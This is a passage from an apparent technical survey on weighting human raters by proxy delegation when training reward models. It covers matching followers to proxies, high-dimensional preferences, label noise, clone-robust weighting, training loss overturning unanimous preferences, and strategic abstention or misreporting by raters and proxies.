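The mistakes do not cancel out, because everyone with mixed answers is assigned to camp A, the larger camp, which ends up with 72 per cent of the votes. Splitting each person's membership between the camps according to probability would avoid this. Someone with two camp-A answers would count as 0.96 of a member of A, someone with mixed answers as 0.6, and someone with two camp-B answers as about 0.09, which brings A's total back to 60 per cent. Chidambaram and colleagues' training method does something similar. It estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each of several types, trains one language model per type on labels weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. Nearest-proxy delegation instead gives each follower's whole vote to one rater.

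Finding the nearest of many raters is harder than choosing between two camps. Suppose a developer has 115 raters, as in the HH dataset, and one of them agrees with a follower on 80 per cent of questions while the other 114 agree on 60 per cent. The developer compares the follower's answers with each rater's on a set of shared questions and picks the rater who matches most often, breaking ties at random.

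| Shared questions | Chance of picking the closest rater |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 19 | 24% |
| 100 | about 95% |

These figures assume that each agreement is independent of the others. With ten questions, about five of the 114 dissimilar raters will match the follower on nine or more by chance, while the truly close rater will do so only 38 per cent of the time. A larger pool is more likely to contain a good proxy for a given follower, but it also produces more false matches, so the follower has to answer more questions before the developer can find that proxy.

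In existing datasets, even two people who have both supplied labels share far fewer than a hundred questions. The datasets' published sizes imply the following averages for a pair of raters.

| Dataset | Items both raters labelled |
|---|---|
| MultiPref | 2.3 |
| CoVal | about 0.3 |
| Community Alignment | about 0.02 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | less than 0.01 |
| HH and PRISM | 0 |

(The figure for Community Alignment assumes exactly ten raters on each of the 2,582 shared prompts.) A developer could fix this by giving every rater and follower the same hundred prompts, but anyone who answers a hundred prompts has already done more labelling than most of the raters in these datasets. The alternative is a model that infers from labels on different prompts that two people have similar tastes. Such a model places people in a space, and delegation works much less well when the space has many dimensions.

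### Why delegation can fail in two dimensions

When opinions lie on a line, delegation never moves the median further from the target, but in two dimensions it can turn a perfect result into a poor one. Suppose people differ on how cautious and how formal an assistant should be, and the usual rule takes the median on each scale separately. Nearly everyone in the population is at (0, 0), and the three active raters are at (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).

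With equal votes, the positions are 3, 0 and 0 on the first scale and 0, 4 and −4 on the second. Both medians are 0, so the result is (0, 0), which is exactly right. Under delegation, everyone chooses the rater at (3, 0), who is 3 away while the others are 4 away. That rater then decides both scales, and the result is wrong by 3. Delegation also raises the error of the mean from 1 to 3.

The proof for a line relied on the plain median always being some rater's position, so it cannot be closer to the target than the nearest rater. In two dimensions, the median can take its first coordinate from one rater and its second from another, so it can be closer to the target than any rater is. Delegation loses this advantage when it gives nearly all the votes to one person.

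The example is extreme because everyone holds the same view. When opinion is spread out, delegation can still help on average, though by less as the number of dimensions, d, grows. Errors on one scale come only from followers who are on the opposite side of the population's median from their proxy. In an evenly spread population, roughly n^((d−1)/d) of the n raters have groups of followers that straddle the median. Each group contains about 1/n of the population, and the groups' errors partly cancel because they fall in both directions. By this rough count, the loss shrinks as 1/n^(1+1/d), compared with 1/n for equal votes. Setting d = 1 gives the earlier rate of 1/n². Ignoring constant factors, delegation among 115 raters would improve on equal votes about 11-fold in two dimensions but only 1.6-fold in ten.

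### Distant neighbours and biased matches

When opinions vary along many dimensions, even the nearest rater is far away. With n raters and d dimensions, the number of raters within a distance z of a follower is roughly proportional to n·z^d, so the typical distance to the nearest one is proportional to n^(−1/d). Suppose opinions are spread evenly over d scales from 0 to 10. The table gives the width, along each scale, of a block that would contain one rater on average.

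| Dimensions | 5 raters | 115 raters | 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

With 1,000 raters and ten dimensions, a follower has to search half the width of every scale to find one rater. Even the nearest rater may therefore disagree with the follower on several matters.

Economists have studied the consequences in matching studies, which may, for instance, estimate the effect of a job-training scheme by comparing each participant with the most similar person who did not take part. Abadie and Imbens (2006) proved that the bias from imperfect matches can be as large as order n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the number of continuous matched characteristics. Sampling error shrinks as 1/√n. With one characteristic, the bias soon becomes negligible, but with three or more it can shrink more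 slowly than the sampling error and eventually exceed it.

The same arithmetic applies to a delegated mean, which copies each follower's position from the nearest rater. In ten dimensions, increasing the number of raters from 100 to 10,000 cuts the sampling error by 90 per cent but lowers the upper limit on the matching bias by only 37 per cent. The bias matters most when the raters are unlike the population, because followers then sit mostly on one side of their proxies and the mismatches add up. Plain delegation does not correct for this, but statisticians can reduce the bias by modelling how answers change with position and adjusting each copied answer for the distance between the follower and the rater.

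### How many dimensions raters' preferences have

How many labels it takes to match raters with suitable proxies depends on how many independent ways people differ, which may be far fewer than the number of prompts. If the population splits into two camps that each agree internally on every prompt, one yes/no fact about each person shows which camp they belong to. But if each person departs from the majority in their own way, there are nearly as many independent differences as prompts.

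Work on personalised reward models gives some reason to think that sparse labels can show who should stand in for whom. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) models each user's scores as a weighted combination of a few shared scoring functions. It reports that ten responses from a new user are enough to estimate the weights and adapt a model's answers to that person. If ten responses usually suffice, people must differ in fairly few main ways.

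This is weaker evidence for delegation than it looks. The method assumes a small number of dimensions, and it can succeed by capturing the main differences while missing many smaller ones. It also estimates a user's position without looking for a similar rater. Ten yes/no answers can form only 1,024 patterns, too few to tell all of Community Alignment's 3,603 raters apart even if every answer were accurate. They can still give a rough estimate of two or three weights, which a developer can use to predict the user's answers directly.

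Mixture models like the one Chidambaram and colleagues use describe raters by a limited number of types instead of by dimensions. They suit delegation better, because any reliable member of a type could act as proxy for the rest. But the developer chooses the number of types, so a good fit with three or four does not show that people fall into three or four types.

Park and colleagues' survey simulations showed that personal details are a poor substitute for a person's own answers. A developer who assigned proxies by age, sex and country would often pair people who have little else in common. Past labels would be a better basis for assigning proxies, but the raters who delegate their votes have none.

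### Proxy voting with incomplete ballots

So far every proxy has been a real rater with their own opinions. In *On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting*, Amanatidis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2023) study how much delegation could achieve if proxies were as helpful as possible. They were motivated by blockchain communities that vote on thousands of funding proposals, too many for anyone to read. In their model, each voter would approve or reject every proposal if fully informed, but has formed an opinion on only a few. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a missing opinion counts as no approval.

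Proxies publish complete ballots. A voter compares a proxy's ballot with their own on the proposals they know about and delegates if the two agree often enough; otherwise they vote directly. A parameter k sets how much agreement voters require. With k = 0, agreement on half the known proposals is enough, while with k = 4, a voter who knows ten proposals accepts at most three disagreements. The proxies know everyone's full preferences, have no interests of their own and coordinate with one another. Ties go to the proposal with the most real support.

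Even under these conditions, a single proxy can fail almost completely. For any k above 0, Amanatidis and colleagues construct elections in which every voter would approve the same proposal, but only two voters support the winner, whatever ballot the proxy publishes. Nobody has looked at the universally popular proposal. The voters come in pairs, and each pair knows two proposals that nobody else approves. Both members approve the first but disagree on the second. Each voter delegates only to a proxy who fully agrees with them, so at most one member of a pair will delegate, and only if the proxy approves the pair's first proposal. The other member also votes for that proposal, which puts it one vote ahead of the popular one.

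Having many followers does not show that a proxy represents them well either. In another example, a proxy attracts every voter but one and still helps elect a proposal that only the remaining voter wants. The followers delegated because they agreed with the proxy on the issues they knew about, but the proxy voted against their wishes on one they had not considered. The same can happen in reward-model training whenever a developer matches people on a few prompts and then delegates their votes on many other prompts.

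The results improve when voters know about the same proposals and are easy to satisfy. If all voters have opinions on the same proposals and k = 0, a single proxy can always get a proposal elected that has at least a third of the best proposal's support, but no proxy can guarantee more than five-eighths. When voters are more demanding (higher k), 2^(k+1) proxies are enough to elect the best proposal, which means 32 proxies for k = 4. Shared knowledge does not help a single proxy if voters insist on nearly complete agreement with it. These findings are a reason to give raters and followers a common set of prompts, which would also solve the problem of too few shared labels.

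Amanatidis and colleagues prove that two proxies can always elect the best proposal when k = 0, even if voters know about different proposals, but the proof relies on a tie-breaker that real developers don't have. One proxy approves everything and the other approves nothing, so their ballots contain no information about what anyone wants. Every voter agrees with one of them at least half the time, so everyone delegates and all the proposals tie. The best one wins only because the model breaks ties in its favour.

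The impossibility result also only partly applies to reward models. It depends on counting a missing opinion as no approval, so a good proposal that few people have seen scores low. Bradley–Terry training ignores missing labels, so an answer that few people have rated can still score high if those people liked it.

Amanatidis and colleagues tested their model on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They sampled 13,000 users and 150 films, then kept only the users who had rated at least 5 per cent of the films and only the films rated by at most 10 per cent of the users. Because no dataset contains opinions that people have not formed, they filled in each user's missing ratings from that user's ratings of similar films. They also added an imaginary film that everyone would like but nobody had rated. They used a simple procedure to build the proxies' ballots one film at a time, aiming to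 attract as many users as possible.

Adding proxies increased the share of users who delegated and brought the winner closer to the best available film, though the improvement came in sudden jumps. Users delegated more readily when the researchers hid more of their opinions, because someone with few known opinions has few chances to disagree with a proxy. Users with few known opinions also had the least evidence that the proxy suited them. Delegation still improved the outcome, but the test made success easier than it would be in practice. The researchers had planted a film that every user supported and hidden that support. They had also derived the missing opinions from the known ones, so a user's known tastes were certain to predict the rest.

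## Whether delegation still helps when labels are noisy

A follower who finds the right proxy also takes on that proxy's mistakes. The theorems on delegation assume that active raters report their exact positions, but real raters contradict themselves. Under delegation, one careless label can count for thousands of people. The damage depends on how noisy the labels are and how unequal the weights become.

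### Follower weights in the training loss

A developer could apply follower weights by multiplying each rater's terms in the Bradley–Terry loss by that rater's weight:

loss = sum over raters of [weight × sum over that rater's labels of ln(1 + exp(−(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)))]

Suppose two raters prefer answer A and one prefers B. With equal votes, A's fitted score is higher than B's by ln 2, or 0.69. Now suppose the two who prefer A have weights of 0.1 each and the one who prefers B has a weight of 0.8. If d is A's score minus B's, the loss becomes 0.2·ln(1 + exp(−d)) + 0.8·ln(1 + exp(d)). It is lowest when the predicted chance of choosing A is 0.2, so B's score is now higher by ln 4, or 1.39.

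That is the right result if 80 per cent of people agree with the heavily weighted rater, but it depends almost entirely on one label. The effective number of raters, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures this dependence. Here it falls from 3 to 1/(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.64), or about 1.5. Random errors affect the weighted average as much as they would a plain average of that many raters.

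Suppose each label has a 20 per cent chance of being the opposite of what the rater prefers. In the example, the weighted vote then favours B 80 per cent of the time, while equal votes do so only 30 per cent of the time. But if all three raters prefer B, equal votes favour B 90 per cent of the time and the weighted vote still does so 80 per cent of the time, because the other two raters can't outvote the proxy when the proxy's label is wrong. Delegation therefore helps only when the raters' actual preferences differ.

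Raters also supply different numbers of labels, so under the formula above, a rater with a weight of 0.1 and 800 labels has as much influence as one with a weight of 0.8 and 100 labels. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) avoids this by averaging each rater's loss over that rater's labels before combining raters. The developer also has to know who supplied each label, and *PEBS* notes that the standard training objective discards this information.

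In datasets such as HH and PRISM, only one rater labels each item. If a model could score each answer independently, follower weights would change nothing, because no item has a second label to weigh against the first. The weights matter only because a reward model scores all answers with the same parameters, so a heavily weighted rater's labels have more effect on how it scores other answers.

### How much noise delegation can tolerate

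The following calculation adds label noise to the model of Cohensius and colleagues, for the mean of opinions spread evenly over [−1, 1]. Each rater reports their true position plus an independent error with an average of zero and variance v. Followers choose the rater whose true position is closest. The errors add v times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With equal votes that sum is 1/n, so

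loss with equal votes = 1/(3n) + v/n

Under delegation, the sum depends on the gaps between raters. The n raters divide the line into n + 1 gaps. If each gap is measured as a share of the population, the expected square of a gap is 2/((n+1)(n+2)) and the expected product of two different gaps is 1/((n+1)(n+2)). A rater with neighbours on both sides carries half of each adjacent gap, so the expected square of that rater's weight is 1.5/((n+1)(n+2)). The lowest and highest raters also carry everyone beyond them, which raises the figure to 3.5/((n+1)(n+2)). Adding up n − 2 inner raters and two outer ones, and including the noise-free loss derived earlier, gives, for two or more raters,

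loss with delegation = 40/((n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4)) + v(1.5n + 4)/((n+1)(n+2))

| Noise variance (v) | Equal votes, 5 raters | Delegation, 5 raters | Equal votes, 25 raters | Delegation, 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.013 | 0.0133 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.041 | 0.0173 | 0.0060 |
| 1/3 | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.0267 | 0.0198 |
| 0.7 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.0413 | 0.0415 |
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.287 | 0.0533 | 0.0592 |

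Delegation does worse than not delegating once the noise variance v exceeds a threshold, which lies between 0.67 and 0.73 for every n from 2 upwards. This is about twice the variance of opinion, which is 1/3. In a large pool, delegation removes nearly all of the sampling error, 1/(3n), but raises the error from noise from v/n to 1.5v/n. The two changes cancel when v is 2/3. The factor of 1.5 means that the effective number of raters is about two thirds of the real number, so votes are much less concentrated than in the three-rater example.

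A developer can combine full follower weights with equal votes. When the two perform equally well, averaging them does better than using either alone. In a large pool with v = 2/3, averaging cuts the loss by about a sixth. The best share of follower weight in the mixture is 2/(2 + 3v), which falls as noise increases but never reaches zero.

Another option is to divide each follower's vote equally among the k nearest raters. In a large pool this changes the noise term from 1.5v/n to (1 + 1/(2k))v/n, so using two raters instead of one raises the threshold to about 1.3. The drawback is that followers near the ends of the scale give part of their vote to raters further away.

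The threshold also depends on how followers choose their proxies. If they choose by the positions that raters report, noise does little harm. Suppose a rater whose true position is 0.2 votes 0.9 by mistake. People near 0.9 then delegate to that rater, and the vote represents them well. But a reward model needs proxies for prompts that followers have not seen. The developer would match followers to raters using old answers and then apply the resulting weights to new labels, and followers could not take the errors in those labels into account.

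### Why few labels make positions uncertain

A position estimated from a few yes/no labels can easily have a noise variance of 0.7, even on a scale only two units wide. Suppose a rater at position x answers "yes" to a question about the scale with probability (1 + x)/2. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as −1, the rater's average answer over many questions is x. A single answer has a variance of 1 − x², which averages 2/3 across the population. With k labels per rater, v is therefore 2/(3k). With one label each, v is 2/3, which is right at the threshold for a large pool.

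Careless answers raise v further. If 20 per cent of labels are reversed, the average answer shrinks to 0.6x. Correcting for this makes v about 2.4/k, so delegation needs at least four labels per rater on the same scale to do better than equal votes. A typical PRISM rater compared answers 19 times. If preferences vary along ten independent scales, that is about two labels per scale, which puts v above 1.

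### How often raters contradict themselves

The newest measurement is the three-day test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where raters repeated 68 per cent of their choices overall, 74 per cent for strong preferences and only 59 per cent for slight ones. If errors are independent, about 15 per cent of strong-preference labels and 29 per cent of slight-preference labels are wrong. The true error rates may be lower, because the study counted a second answer of "about the same" as a failure to repeat the choice. The researchers considered slight preferences too unreliable and tested their models only on strong ones.

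Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared the scores that the same person gave to near-identical items. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 per cent of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the same was true of 36 per cent of 673 pairs. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

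Some of these people probably had no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which the same person gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They judged that the content gave no plausible basis for a preference in 57 per cent of cases, and that the person had formed a view on the spot in 32 per cent. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested how firmly people hold their choices by secretly swapping the answer they had picked for the one they had rejected. Of the 50 participants, who each saw four swaps, 39 noticed none.

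The calculation above assumes that errors average out to zero, which may also be wrong. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving less weight to inconsistent labels, but leave open whether this improves reward models. Matching followers to raters by their labels would similarly reduce the weight of inconsistent raters, because someone who answers at random does not closely resemble anyone. If lenient raters are also the inconsistent ones, lenient followers might end up with stricter proxies.

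Agreement between different people is easier to measure, and many more datasets include it. *AttuneBench* (2026) collected choices from three people on replies meant to test emotional intelligence. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) counted the pairs on which raters clearly disagreed in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports agreement before and after quality checks, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) collects early results. Some sources report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

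| Material | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional-intelligence replies | 57.6% of choices, on average between two raters | *AttuneBench* |
| HH | 56.1% between new participants and existing labels | *Aligning to Illusions* |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | kappa 0.89 | Wang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | clear disagreement on about 39% of pairs | *Diverging Preferences* |
| HelpSteer2 | clear disagreement on 24% of pairs | *Diverging Preferences* |
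| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | kappa 0.47 at first, 0.71 after checks | *HelpSteer2* |
| Instruction-following answers (2022) | 72.6% between raters | *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |

The high values for the two HelpSteer datasets come partly from selection, since both kept only the three labels that agreed most. The low values do not measure noise alone. Coyne notes that agreement between raters is a sensible check when they all judge against one standard, but not when their labels are meant to show what a varied population prefers. If 20 per cent of labels were wrong at random, two people with identical preferences would agree 68 per cent of the time. Agreement of 58 per cent therefore suggests some real differences in preference, although the tasks behind the two figures differ.

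Errors of this size also weaken delegation on yes/no questions. In the earlier example where disagreement rates run from 0 to 0.66, delegation did better than equal votes with up to about 35 raters when there was no label noise. If 20 per cent of all labels are wrong, delegation's error rate with five raters is 27 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for equal votes, but it does worse than equal votes from 13 raters onwards. If 15 per cent are wrong, it does worse from 15 onwards. The dominant rater's mistakes limit how far extra raters can reduce delegation's error rate, while equal votes keep improving. CoVal has about 17 raters per item, which is well below the crossover without noise but above it at both of these noise levels.

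### When a better-informed proxy helps

Noise can also be a reason to delegate, because followers make mistakes too. In Green-Armytage's model, where less informed people make larger errors, someone who delegates replaces their own error with the distance between their position and the proxy's, plus the proxy's error. They should delegate when the expected square of that sum is smaller than the expected square of their own error.

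Suppose a follower's own vote on a complicated question would typically be off by 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, giving an expected squared error of 9. A proxy's position differs from the follower's by 1 point, and the proxy typically makes an error of 1 point, independent of that difference. Delegating lowers the follower's expected squared error to 1 + 1 = 2. Green-Armytage proves that the option to delegate never raises a person's expected error, provided people know how well informed they and their possible proxies are.

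However, what is best for each follower may not be best for the group, as in the example of the 1,001 voters. Green-Armytage acknowledges that independent errors cancel out in a large electorate, so better individual votes improve the group's decision mainly when voters are few or share a bias.

For reward models, this argument is strongest on technical prompts. A follower who can't tell which of two programs works benefits from delegating the vote to someone who can, but the developer would then have to match followers to proxies by knowledge as well as by similarity.

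In *Efficient Crowdsourcing via Proxy Voting* (2018), Cohensius, Ben Porat and colleagues tested whether similarity alone can find the better-informed raters. Some workers, called leaders, answered every question in a survey. Followers answered a random fifth of the questions, and each gave their vote to the leader whose answers were closest to their own. The researchers compared this with equal votes, using the same total number of answers for both methods, enough for 12 complete surveys. Delegation used a third of those answers to match followers to leaders, which left enough for eight leaders.

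| Task | Change in error with delegation |
|---|---|
| Matching flags to countries | −31.2% |
| Recognising the Golden Gate Bridge | −13.0% |
| Identifying heads of countries | −10.0% |
| Identifying dog breeds | −9.7% |
| Estimating the height of buildings | −7.2% |
| Counting dots | −1.5% |
| Choosing which picture has more dots | +1.9% |

The researchers found that more accurate leaders attracted more followers. This can happen only if workers really differ in accuracy, which may explain the results at the two ends of the table. On the flags, workers' scores varied very widely. On the dot comparisons, they got 42 per cent of the answers wrong on average, and their scores varied only slightly more than they would by luck alone, so followers had little basis for choosing a leader. Delegation then reduced the number of full sets of answers without selecting more accurate ones.

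These tasks are closer to reward-model training than most delegation experiments are, since the labels were noisy and each follower answered only a few questions. But every question had a right answer, so the results show that similarity can help find accurate workers, not that it finds people with the same values.

### Weighting answers instead of raters

The closest existing use of such weights in reward learning applies them to answers. Language models often produce near-duplicate answers, and adding another copy can change the scores from a Bradley–Terry fit, as it can with the Borda rule. To address this, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, represent answers as points in a space and weight each sampled answer by the share of that space closer to it than to any other sampled answer. Training then multiplies the term for each comparison by the weights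 of both answers.

This is the same calculation as nearest-proxy delegation, with sampled answers as the proxies and all possible answers as the followers. Suppose the space is a unit square with answers at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the copy and the original together get 0.42. If every answer had equal weight, the original would have had a third of the total before the copy was added, and the pair would have half afterward.

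Procaccia and colleagues prove that if a new answer is close enough to an existing one, the two receive nearly the same score and every other score hardly changes. The proof assumes that similar answers appeal similarly to each rater and that the data show the true share of people who prefer each answer in every pair. They also trained small networks on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate raters with different tastes. Adding near-duplicates moved the highest scores from romantic descriptions to ones about art under ordinary training, but hardly changed the results under weighted training. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on how the developer measures similarity between answers.

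The same reasoning suggests that follower weights would stop a group of near-identical raters from gaining influence through numbers alone. But when labels are noisy, near-identical raters are useful, because averaging their labels cancels some of their mistakes. Nearest-proxy weights can lose this benefit. In the square, the copy receives a weight of 0.395 and the original only 0.025, although they are almost the same. If they were two raters, nearly all their combined influence would depend on one person's labels. Splitting the weight equally would represent the same followers with less noise.

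### When training overturns a unanimous preference

A reward model can fail to follow the labels and weights even when both are perfect. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves the theorem mentioned earlier, that a model with linear scores can overturn a unanimous preference when trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or any of a wide range of others.

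*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with one rater and three answers. Each answer's score is a weighted sum of its two features. For instance, answer P could have features (1, 0), Q (0, 0) and R (−0.01, 0.01). If the rater's feature weights are 0.1 and 1, the rater scores P at 0.1, R at 0.009 and Q at 0, and so prefers R to Q.

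The model learns its two feature weights, whose squares must sum to 1. P differs greatly from both other answers, almost entirely in the first feature, so the loss is lowest when nearly all the weight is on that feature. R then scores about −0.01 and Q scores 0, which reverses the rater's preference between them. Correcting this order would add more loss on the two comparisons with P than it would remove on the comparison between Q and R.

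With several raters, the feature weights need no explicit limit. When raters disagree about a pair, any large gap between its scores conflicts with someone's label, which keeps the weights small. Label noise can have the same effect, since a rater who chooses A once and B once also adds conflicting terms to the loss.

Follower weights do not remove the problem, because raters who all agree on a pair still agree after the developer reweights them, and the model can still rank that pair against their preference to fit other comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy construct such failures with two camps of raters for any majority share between a half and 1, and they extend the result to polynomial scores of any fixed degree and to small neural networks. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a linear model preserves unanimous preferences if the compared answers differ equally often in every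 direction and by the same amount. Choosing which answers raters compare is therefore a more promising remedy for this failure than reweighting the raters.

The features also limit which disagreements a model can represent. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) note in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that if two answers have identical features, the model must give them the same score whatever raters prefer. Follower weights can't change that. Richer features let the model distinguish the answers, but may reveal cycles in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. In their experiments, which included ratings of jokes and sushi, an intermediate number of features often fitted the preferences best.

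### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model with raters weighted by how many others delegated to them. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* comes close, but it weights raters by their chance of selection for a representative panel. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) copies the labels of underrepresented groups until the data match the population, which is a form of post-stratification.

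Other work uses delegation without training a reward model on the result. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), the voters are groups of answers sampled from a language model, and they delegate to groups with similar answers. *Solidago* (2022), which describes the scoring system of the Tournesol platform, proposes letting users delegate because most are not very active, but leaves this to future work.

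## Whether raters and proxies can manipulate the result

Raters may distort a result on purpose as well as through carelessness. A rater can abstain, a follower can name the wrong proxy, and a proxy can report false preferences. When opinions lie on a line and the rule is the delegated median, abstaining does no harm and followers never gain by lying, but proxies often do.

### Choosing whether to take part

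Cohensius and colleagues assume that raters know one another's positions, cannot lie about their own, and do not vote if their vote would not change the result. For the four raters at 1, 3, 6 and 7, with a target of 5, equal votes give a result of 3 if the median is the lower of the two middle positions. The rater at 7 can leave without changing the result, because the median of 1, 3 and 6 is also 3. The raters at 1 and 6 can then leave as well, so only the rater at 3 remains. The rater at 1 now has a reason to return, because the lower of two positions decides the result. The rater at 3 then has no influence and leaves, so the result settles at 1.

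Cohensius and colleagues prove that, for any set of raters, the only stable outcome is for the lowest rater to vote alone. A larger pool makes the result worse, because the lowest of many raters is more extreme than the lowest of a few. In a population spread evenly over [−1, 1], the loss is 0.52 with five raters and 0.86 with 25, compared with 0.14 and 0.04 when everyone votes.

The collapse depends on how the rule breaks ties. If the median of an even number of votes is the average of the two middle ones, an extra vote nearly always pulls the result towards the person who casts it. Everyone then has a reason to vote, and the plain median works as usual. This weakens the collapse as an argument for delegation.

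Under delegation, the result is the position of the active rater closest to the population's median, as proved earlier. In the example, this is the rater at 6, who always wants to vote because voting makes their own position the result. The other raters then abstain because they can't change it. The result is 6, the same as when all four vote, but it now depends entirely on one rater's labels.

Abstention distorts the mean less. With equal votes, only raters who are already at the mean abstain, which doesn't change the result. Under delegation, the lowest and highest raters always gain by voting. In an evenly spread population, no rater between them affects the result, so the raters at 3 and 6 abstain. The other two then have weights of 4 and 6 out of 10 and produce a mean of 4.6, the same as when all four vote.

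When opinion is unevenly distributed, a rater who joins takes followers from the neighbours on both sides, and the mean moves up if opinion is denser on the lower side. If opinion has a single peak in the middle, joining usually moves the mean the way the rater wants, and everyone may take part. In a polarised population with a dip in the middle, joining tends to move the mean the other way, and at most two raters on each side of the result remain active. Cohensius and colleagues compare these raters to an extreme and a moderate party on both the left and the right.

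On a long list of yes/no questions, raters are very unlikely to change the result by strategically staying away, under either system. Almost every rater takes part when votes are equal, because each one's vote decides at least one question. With delegation, the most conventional rater takes part and decides every question.

This model suits volunteers better than paid raters, who take part for the money. Even volunteers seldom know enough about everyone else to tell whether their own vote matters.

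### Why followers gain nothing under the median

A follower can lie by claiming a false position or, equivalently, by naming a proxy who is not the nearest. Bielous and Meir prove that lying never helps the follower under the delegated median, provided that the follower equally dislikes results that are the same distance above or below their true position.

A follower whose position is above the population's median cannot get a closer winner by misreporting that position. Reporting a different position above the median changes nothing. Reporting one below it can only lower the median, which may make a lower proxy win. But the original winner was at least as close to the true median as that lower proxy, and the follower is above the median, so the lower proxy is no closer to the follower either.

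The delegated mean lacks this protection. With proxies at 1, 3, 6 and 7 and a mean of 4.6, a follower at 6.2 would do better to choose the proxy at 7 than the nearer one at 6, because that raises the mean more. If all followers do this, those above the result choose 7, those below it choose 1, and the mean settles at 4.375. Its distance from the target of 5 grows from 0.4 to 0.625, only slightly better than the 0.75 under equal votes. Bradley–Terry training is closer to taking the mean of opinions than the median, so the mean is the more relevant case for reward models.

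### How proxies gain by moving towards the middle

In Bielous and Meir's example, two proxies stand at −1 and 1.5, and one follower stands at 0. Honest voting gives −1. If the proxy at 1.5 claims to be at 0.9, the follower is 0.9 away from that position and 1 away from the other proxy, so the follower's vote goes to the lying proxy and the result becomes 0.9. The lying proxy much prefers this to −1, and this result is also slightly closer to the overall median of 0.

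Some proxy can gain in this way exactly when there are proxies on both sides of the overall median and none on it. The nearest proxy wins under honest voting, so a proxy on the other side can claim to be at the median, win, and get a result they prefer. If a proxy is already at the median, the others can change the result only by claiming a position on the opposite side of the median from their own, which they like less. If all the proxies are on one side, the closest already wins, and another could win only by claiming a position further from their own than the winner's is.

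Under these conditions, someone could gain by lying in most random samples. The exception is a sample in which all raters fall on the same side of the population's median, though such a sample is worse in most other respects. With five raters drawn from a large population, it occurs only one time in 16.

Proxies may keep responding to one another's lies. Bielous and Meir prove that if proxies start by reporting their true positions, and go back to doing so whenever the truth serves them as well as any lie, the result never ends up further from the true median than under honest voting. In the example, the result stays between −1 and 1.

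The result reaches the true median if two more conditions hold. No proxy may claim a position on the opposite side of the median from their real one, and proxies must not shrink their moves so fast that progress stalls. Suppose the two proxies can only claim positions in steps of 0.1. After the claim of 0.9, the first proxy answers with −0.8, the second with 0.7, and so on until the result is 0. A scale with fixed steps always satisfies the second condition. Bielous and Meir show that on a continuous scale, ever smaller moves can leave the result jumping between values near −0.5 and 0.5.

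Proxies that see only one another's positions cannot tell whether a lie would help or backfire, so they have no safe reason to lie. This can change if they know slightly more. In another example, proxies at −30 and 90 have followers at −50, 0 and 10, and they learn who won but not where the followers stand. If both report honestly, the result is −30, while the overall median is 0.

When the first proxy wins, the second learns that the median is below 30, the halfway point, so it claims 29 and wins. The first proxy doesn't know where the median is and responds with 25, which is on the wrong side of it. Any move back might then lose to the rival, so the result stays at 25. This is closer to the median than −30 was, but the sum of everyone's distances from the result rises from 210 to 235. If each proxy instead chooses the claim that minimises its greatest possible regret, both stay on their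 own sides of the median, and the result converges to the true median under the same condition on shrinking moves.

All of this assumes that proxies vote the same position they used to attract followers. That assumption can fail if a developer matches followers to raters on a questionnaire and then applies the weights to new labels. In the first example, the second proxy could claim 0.9 on the questionnaire, win the follower, and then label as someone at 1.5 would. The result would be 1.5 away from the median instead of 1, which violates the bound.

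### Exaggerated preferences in reward-model training

Idealised reward-model training follows the Borda rule, which is easy to manipulate. In the 23-ballot example, C has 25 pairwise wins, B has 24 and A has 20. Nine people rank the options B, C, A. If two of them falsely report that they prefer A to C, C drops to 23 wins and A rises to 22, so B comes first. A single proxy with two votes could do the same. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that raters can also influence the scores through which comparisons they supply.

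*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care about how the trained model behaves. Each rater's score for an answer is again a weighted sum of the answer's features. The developer estimates each rater's weights from their labels and trains the model to give the answer with the highest average score.

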